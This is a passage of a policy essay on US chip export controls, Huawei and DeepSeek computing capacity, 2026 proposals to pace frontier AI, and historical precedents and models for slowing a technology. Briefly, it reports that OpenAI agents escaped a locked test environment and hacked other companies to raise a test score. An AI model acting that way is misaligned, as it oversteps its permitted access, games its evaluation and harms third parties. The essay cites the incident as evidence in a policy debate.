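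Other economists have found more research spending and more patents among listed firms and among their Chinese suppliers. The findings about suppliers and targets are consistent. If Huawei can't buy an American component, a Chinese company that makes a worse one gains a large customer and a reason to improve it, as the theory of directed technical change predicts. The findings about the listed firms are harder to reconcile. The studies use different patents and different comparison groups, and an unlisted competitor that picks up a listed firm's business is a poor comparison. Chinese officials also reward companies for filing patents, and probably reward those under American sanctions most.

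*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) looks at fields of technology instead of firms. In restricted fields, American applications for patents in China fell by 12 to 40 percent relative to other fields, while applications by inventors from China and other countries did not fall significantly. Companies apply for patents where they want legal protection, so the drop may mean that Americans expected to sell less in China, not that China learned less from them. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad, and the study suggests they did so because they saw less chance of selling to Americans.

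*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces scientific phrases in Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers used them in papers. It finds that China increasingly draws on its own science. This limits what the United States can withhold, although a country that trains as many scientists as China would probably have become more self-reliant under any American policy.

The cost to American suppliers is better documented. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that suppliers stopped selling to the restricted Chinese customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' combined stock-market value fell by $130 billion, which reflects investors' expectations rather than measured lost sales. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*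 accepts that the controls cost American companies money but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the worst outcome is for a third country to sell China what the Americans won't. Thales Alenia tried to do this with satellites, but no company outside China has offered Chinese buyers a substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

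China's substitutes for restricted AI chips have become good enough for serious commercial use. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published data from two hours of running its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system was handling substantial customer traffic. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, or word fragments. The model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens a second.

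Those are fast responses to very long requests, but DeepSeek had stored most of the input from earlier requests, which saves a great deal of computation. It also released software that runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's, so it isn't tied to Huawei. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They say DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power, while Huawei needs a leading AI developer to show what its chips can do.

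Answering users is also easier than training a new model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open how close China is to training its best models entirely on Chinese hardware. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

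### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The evidence of delay comes from satellite photographs. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much power it could use from the number and size of its cooling units, because computers turn the electricity they use into heat that the building must remove. Blurred colours on some fans showed that they were turning. From the power estimate, the opening dates and Huawei's sales, they estimated that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76 percent of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the whole site is equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s.

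Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger has a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and all of them together would have only about 60 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

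Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the same site had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025 and four times as many in August 2026. The American company xAI had opened a data centre with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, so on this measure Huawei was about two years behind.

A single site is an imperfect guide to a country's computing power, since China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, but total production shows a similar picture. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei is producing about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that the United States restricted in December 2024. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it can get from Chinese factories, it would have about as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that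 its output would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips will do nine times as much computing with each gigabyte.

Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad in September 2026 because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Huawei has therefore found a market for its chips, but its customers still have less computing power than they want.

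China trails America by much less in AI models than in hardware. Parekh reports that researchers at DeepSeek put the gap between the best models at three to six months. Foreign data centres and efficient methods help to explain why the gap in models is smaller. So does distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. American companies have been cracking down on distillation since September, and the DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if the companies stopped it completely.

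### China without the controls

The controls can make Chinese chipmaking grow and still reduce China's total computing power. The figures in this example are made up.

| Computing power available to Chinese companies | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| On foreign chips, bought, smuggled or rented | 90 | 25 |
| On Chinese chips | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

In the table, Chinese chips provide three and a half times as much computing power as they would have without the controls, and Chinese companies have 40 percent less in total. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is evidence about the computing power from Chinese chips (second row), and the size of Horinger is evidence about the total (third row). Both describe only what happened with the controls (right-hand column), so to measure the controls' effect we would also need to know what would have happened without them (left-hand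 column).

The long-run effect depends on growth rates. Suppose China's total computing power would have grown by half each year without the controls, and that the supply of foreign chips under the controls stays at 25. If Chinese chip output doubles every year, China has more computing power with the controls than without them from the fourth year on. If Chinese output also grows by only half each year, China never reaches the total it would have had without the controls.

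The left-hand column is difficult to estimate even for Chinese chips. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019. It was made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, until the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Without controls, Huawei might be selling a better Ascend chip today, made in Taiwan. The limits on chips gave Chinese manufacturers more customers, while the limits on tools and memory made those customers harder to supply. An estimate of the overall effect has to separate these two effects.

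Any estimate of the controls' effect also has to allow for what Beijing would have done anyway. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* credits the controls with a major shift towards Chinese chips since 2022. But the shift has been clearest in older kinds of chip, where Chinese capacity grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. The Chinese government began subsidising the industry heavily in 2014, eight years before the first chip controls. American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones on AI data centres, so xAI's Colossus 2 might well be larger than anything in China even if Huawei could buy whatever it wanted.

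Sales of the H200 in 2026 cannot show what Chinese companies would have bought if the United States had never imposed controls. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* had warned that three million of these chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia took in its last quarter of sales would have bought about 80,000. But American officials still had to approve each customer, and Beijing was blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones. Four years of controls had given Beijing a strong reason to do so.

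## What the history implies for slowing AI

The slowdown proposals that AI developers backed in 2026 are for delays, outside inspection, or the means to slow down later. A one-year delay can succeed where a permanent ban would fail, so the historical cases apply differently to these proposals than to a ban.

### What the proposals ask for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted these tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee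 Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment. They reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in the title is that each company might prefer that all slow down, but each loses customers if it slows down alone.

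Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a way out in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
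3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

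In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems by themselves), and pacing of the most advanced models. For example, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely.

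Critics disagree about who should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning the race. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, would rather have AI leaders find their own solutions than let politicians solve the problem.

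The history of guilds gives some support to Karpf's suspicion. Guilds often defended their rules as a guarantee of quality, but the rules also kept out competitors. A large AI company can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new one can. However, most guilds restricted other people's techniques, while Amodei is asking for limits on Anthropic's own main product. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 are a closer precedent, although they had no shareholders and gave up only a few kinds of experiment.

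### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race in two ways and that Amodei's plan would harm America's chances in both. One is to be first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The other is to supply the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on, which anyone can download and modify. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants someone to remain responsible for each new model and able to withdraw it, but no developer can withdraw a model that other people have copied.

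For open-weight models, this argument about relocation is stronger than most of the historical ones. A weaver who wanted a ribbon loom had to find somebody to build or smuggle it, while a software company that can't get an American open-weight model can download a Chinese one the same afternoon. If the two models are similar in quality, nearly every user blocked by American rules would switch, so leakage among users would be close to 100 percent. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but Leavy argues that the safety requirements could have the same effect.

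The argument is weaker for the race to superintelligence. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and export controls stop them from buying the ones that American companies would leave idle. If they continued at their previous pace, the United States would lose some of its lead, but no AI development would have moved abroad. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei responds to the worry about the lead by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

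Amodei's plan therefore combines restraint at home with suppression abroad. These may conflict, because export controls make it safer for American companies to slow down but give the Chinese government less reason to accept limits of its own if it sees the controls as an attempt to keep China behind. The two governments have at least begun to cooperate on AI incidents, and Amodei praises the White House for its steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting them.

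### Does a backlash always fail?

In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on Murano, asked the ruler of Venice to act against the printing press. He complained that printers were corrupting young readers with cheap copies of Ovid and ruining scribes. The ruler ignored him. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* compares de Strata with the Luddites, who had little more success. The British textile industry employed up to a million people in the 1810s, but there were never more than a few thousand active Luddites. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Most of the public stood to gain from cheaper cloth and gave the Luddites little support.

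According to the article, opposition to AI will probably go the same way. Law students will resent software that takes the work of junior lawyers, but most people will enjoy lower legal fees. Workers have very rarely blocked a new technology entirely in the long run.

The words "entirely" and "in the long run" make that claim much easier to defend but much less useful for judging a slowdown. England kept gig mills out for more than two centuries, though not forever, and someone who wants two more years of safety research needs only a short delay. The argument also concerns people who oppose a technology because it threatens their income, whereas governments got rid of nearly all CFCs because of the harm they did, even though their makers had strong reasons to defend them.

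The author also has doubts about the comparison. AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who make up a much larger share of the population than skilled textile workers did and have far more influence over politics and the press. A reader who replied to the article thinks this understates the difference, because workers displaced by earlier machines could do other jobs, while AI may be able to do those jobs too.

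If professionals resist AI, they will probably have more success in limiting its use than its development. Doctors and lawyers already control who may practise in their fields, much as guilds did, and could insist that a licensed person approve every diagnosis or contract. They have no such authority over a company training a model. Their opposition might therefore slow the spread of AI through hospitals and courts without delaying the development of the most capable systems.

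### Have societies shown that they can hold back?

Katja Grace's 2022 essay drew the opposite conclusion from history. She listed technologies that societies had slowed or avoided, from human genetic engineering to nuclear power, and argued that restraint was an ordinary part of life that people concerned about AI had dismissed too quickly. She also questioned whether AI developers were really in an arms race. In an arms race, each side is better off building the weapon whatever the other does. A developer that thinks the winner's AI will probably kill everyone gains nothing by winning, and would do better to convince its rivals of the danger.

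That argument works only on developers who share her estimate of the danger. If one company puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent and another at 1 percent, the second may keep racing even though both want to survive. Evidence that changes the second company's mind could slow it more than a rule it wants to evade. This is one reason the incident at OpenAI mattered. Altman had been a leading advocate of speed, but afterwards he said developers might have to pace themselves.

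Later collections of cases, such as AI Impacts', confirm that restraint happens, but the people able to build the technology may often have had little to gain from it. AI developers have a great deal to gain. According to Karpf, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. The company could not earn anything like that, but even a small fraction of it is a far greater incentive than any vaccine company had to run challenge trials.

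Another objection is that AI needs no special restraint because its effects will be slow anyway. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes the invention of AI methods, the development of products and their adoption. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet.

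The history of adoption supports them, but a slow spread doesn't help if the danger comes at an earlier stage. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies from inside a test, before the agents had any customers. Amodei reports that AI systems have been speeding up the invention of their successors since about the summer of 2026, and slow adoption does least to hold back that stage.

### Mokyr and Acemoglu on AI

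The two economists whose work this history draws on throughout have reached different views of AI. Mokyr remains an optimist about technology. In a November 2026 interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*, he called the investment in AI "something of a speculative bubble" but added that this was not abnormal. He sees no evidence that people will run out of ideas, since much innovation recombines old ones, and better access to knowledge makes that easier. According to the programme's summary, which does not quote him on this, he wants to move faster despite the bubble because ageing populations and climate change are urgent problems.

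Mokyr's optimism has good historical support, because technical progress has kept raising living standards for about 250 years. It is a weaker guide to how fast a society should introduce a technology that might cause a catastrophe. The innovations he studied mostly failed one at a time and in one place, so people could learn from a bad one before trying the next. He is more worried about institutions, including the public bodies that decide which claims are well established. Any plan like Amodei's depends on such bodies, because someone has to judge whether a model is safe and those who disagree have to accept the decision.

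Acemoglu expects much less from AI. He estimates that it will raise productivity by only about 0.55 percent over the next decade and that companies will find it profitable to automate about 5 percent of tasks in the near term (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He published similar figures in 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then, so his estimates may well prove too low.

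He wants to change what AI does more than how fast it improves. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026), he proposes tools that help people do their jobs, such as software that predicts which students will struggle so that teachers can help them. He would tax labour and capital at the same rate, because a tax system that favours machines encourages firms to replace workers. He would also subsidise demonstration projects, tax digital advertising, and create markets where experts can sell high-quality data.

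These policies try to redirect innovation through prices, which fits his theory of directed technical change. They don't require an agreement with China, because a country that wants better tools for its teachers benefits whatever other countries do. Noahpinion's *Book review*, a critique of *Power and Progress*, objects that Acemoglu and Johnson offer too little support for the claim that society can steer innovators towards helping workers. Evidence from cotton and farm machinery shows that inventors do respond to changes in profit. But the goal in those cases was simple, whereas a tax official can't easily tell whether software will help an accountant or replace one.

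Acemoglu is stricter about AI systems that act on their own. He suspects that developers are creating "distorted intelligence", meaning systems that pursue the measures used in their training in ways nobody intended. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, debated this with him on social media in October. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, describes Acemoglu's remedy as walls on use that would confine AI to safe domains, treating it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

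Gans objects that walls would stop people from experimenting. If governments had built them a few years ago, he argues, most people would never have used AI, start-ups would have had no chance, and a few insiders would have done all the exploring. He would deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with the harms that people cause. Acemoglu doesn't want insiders to decide either. He argues that a technology important enough to change every part of life needs democratic control, not direction by experts alone.

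Gans makes a theoretical version of this objection. Some harms, such as the loss of jobs, are hard to measure until people use a technology in real markets, so slowing its use also slows the discovery of those harms. But *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his study, adds that learning by use works much better if people can withdraw or repair the technology afterwards. Whether they can do so is also central to the model Acemoglu wrote with Todd Lensman.

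### When slow adoption is best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe.

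Let Q_O and Q_N be the quality of the old and new technologies and g_O and g_N their growth rates. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. A sector that is using the new technology when it arrives has a probability η of being unable to switch back, and then suffers damage of δ × Q_N every year. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value future output than present output, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. Society should switch a sector to the new technology when

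αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the yearly risk that a disaster arrives and traps the sector, and the bracket is the value lost if that happens. Without risk of disaster, the right side is zero and every sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule by assuming a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and an even chance that a sector gets stuck. They let damage range from one to five times the sector's output, and they set the old technology's growth at 2 percent a year and the discount rate at 4 percent. With these numbers, the formula gives the share of sectors that should have switched if no disaster has happened yet.

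| Years since the start | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors using the new technology if it grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, a technology that grows faster should spread more slowly. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. The other is that a fast-growing technology will produce most of its benefits far in the future, so waiting a few years gives up relatively few of them. But in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

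Companies left to themselves adopt too early, because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. A tax can correct this, but it may have to be very high. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, companies bear damage equal to the square root of the social damage. With growth of 2.6 percent, the right initial tax on the most dangerous sector is about 99 percent of its output. A government that can't set a different tax for each sector could instead ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until people know more, and let companies in the other sectors choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, under their assumptions, some ban of this kind is always better than leaving companies alone.

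Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) welcomed an early version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper for setting out which assumptions a case for slowing AI might need. The most doubtful assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If Gans is right that they learn mainly through use, waiting is less valuable, and a trial in a few sectors would be better than barring everyone from using it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave it for future work.

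The delays of roughly 40 and 60 years also depend heavily on how soon a hidden danger would become apparent. If a coming disaster would appear after five years on average instead of 20, full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about 21 years instead of about 43. AI has changed so much in the past five years that a wait of 20 years for the first clear evidence seems too long.

The paper gives less support to the proposals of 2026 than its title suggests. In the model, the new technology keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody uses it. Slow adoption therefore delays only its use, like Acemoglu's walls, and the model can't show whether a company should delay training its next system. The model also has only one economy, and a planner would gain less by waiting if they knew that a foreign country would adopt the technology anyway and that the damage would cross the border.

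### How AI compares with the historical cases

| Technology | Leading producers | Chokepoint | Ease of copying | Military value | Does the harm cross borders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spinning machines | many | none | moderate, with a skilled worker | low | no |
| Encryption software | many | none | very high | high | partly |
| CFCs | a few large companies | none | moderate | low | yes |
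| Edited babies | many laboratories | none | moderate | low | hardly |
| Advanced AI | a few companies, mainly American and Chinese | chips, fast memory and chipmaking tools | high for published models, low for training new ones | high | yes for cyberattacks, less for lost jobs |

AI has few producers, which made CFCs easier to control, but it also has military value, which made biological weapons hard to control. Governments can use chokepoints in chipmaking to limit who trains the largest models. None of the older technologies in the table had a similar chokepoint, so smuggled looms and exported encryption are not good evidence that controls on AI must fail.

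Once a company has trained a model, though, the chokepoint matters much less. Anyone can copy published weights, and rivals can train their own models on the outputs of a paid service, which is called distillation. Willison reports that Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Rules that apply before training or release are therefore more likely to work than rules that try to recall a model afterwards.

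The agreement to phase out CFCs is the most encouraging precedent, but refrigerators work about as well with other chemicals. A company or an army that wants the most capable AI has no equally good substitute. Governments would also have to worry that rivals were cheating on limits to military AI, as the Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons. Large data centres are easier to detect than biological weapons laboratories, though, which would give inspectors an advantage.

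Every kind of rule is harder to write when a technology changes quickly. Britain took about ten years to stop applying the red flag laws to petrol cars. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A legislature that needs several years to correct a badly drafted definition could restrict the wrong systems for most of that time. But when a technology changes this quickly, a one-year delay is worth as much to safety researchers as a much longer delay would once have been.

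The factor in the last column determines whether relocation defeats a rule's purpose. A country may be able to protect its own translators from AI even if translators abroad lose their jobs. But if it restricts a system for fear of a worldwide cyberattack and a foreign company builds the same system, the rule has only delayed the risk. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how far behind the foreign company is and how fast it moves.

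### How much time a pause could buy

The following illustration uses made-up numbers. Suppose all the companies in the leading country pause for T months, while a rival country that is g months behind advances at r times the leader's normal pace. If progress is measured in months of the leader's normal work, and the leader is at zero when the pause begins, the rival starts at −g and ends the pause at rT − g.

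If T is no more than g/r, the rival hasn't passed the leader by then. The most advanced AI in the world is where it was at the start, so the pause has delayed it by the full T months. If T is more than g/r, the rival has moved ahead, and the delay at the end of the pause is

T − (rT − g) = g + T(1 − r)

With a gap of 8 months and a pause of 24, the results are as follows.

| Rival's pace during the pause (r) | Delay to the world's most advanced AI | Leader's position at the end |
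|---|---|---|
| 0 (the rival pauses too) | 24 months | 8 months ahead |
| 0.5 | 20 months | 4 months behind |
| 0.75 | 14 months | 10 months behind |
| 1 | 8 months | 16 months behind |

In the row where r is 0.5, people who care mainly about safety have gained 20 of the 24 months they wanted, but people who care mainly about staying ahead have lost, so both groups could cite that row as proof that they were right.

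When r is 1, the pause delays the world's most advanced AI only by the length of the original lead, however long the pause lasts. With a lead of 8 months, a 10-year pause would cause the same 8-month delay as a two-year pause, and would leave the original leader 112 months behind.

r falls during a pause if the rival has been relying on the leader. A rival that learns from the leader's models and published research may keep up while the leader is moving, but it runs out of new things to copy when the leader stops. Suppose it catches up in 8 months at the leader's earlier pace, then advances at half that pace. In the remaining 16 months of the pause it gets 8 months ahead, so the delay is 16 months instead of the 8 we would predict from its earlier speed. DeepSeek researchers guess that their gap with American models could grow to nine months without distillation. This suggests that copying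 helps them, but we can't tell from it how fast they would advance alone.

Researchers who leave for the rival country raise r. If they raise it from 0.5 to 0.75, the delay falls from 20 months to 14. If they raised it to 1.5, the rival would end a 24-month pause 28 months beyond the leader's starting point, and the world's most advanced AI would arrive 4 months *earlier* than without the pause. r is unlikely to rise that far while the rival is short of chips, because researchers can't do the same work without enough computing power. A pause would also probably drive few researchers away if it let them keep their jobs and work on safety.

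The calculation leaves out a possible overhang, which is a burst of progress after a pause. AI Impacts rarely found such bursts in other technologies. If leading companies built data centres during a joint 24-month pause and made up 6 of the lost months soon after resuming, the lasting delay could fall to 18 months.

Amodei's suggested wait of 90 days is much shorter than these pauses. It is about the low end of the three-to-six-month lead that DeepSeek researchers thought American models had over Chinese ones, so a rival moving at full speed would at most catch up during a single wait. But the wait would apply each time a much stronger model was ready to help build the next. If the gap is six months and the rival neither waits nor slows down, two waits would eliminate it. Each further wait would then put the leader three months behind without further delaying the world's most advanced AI.
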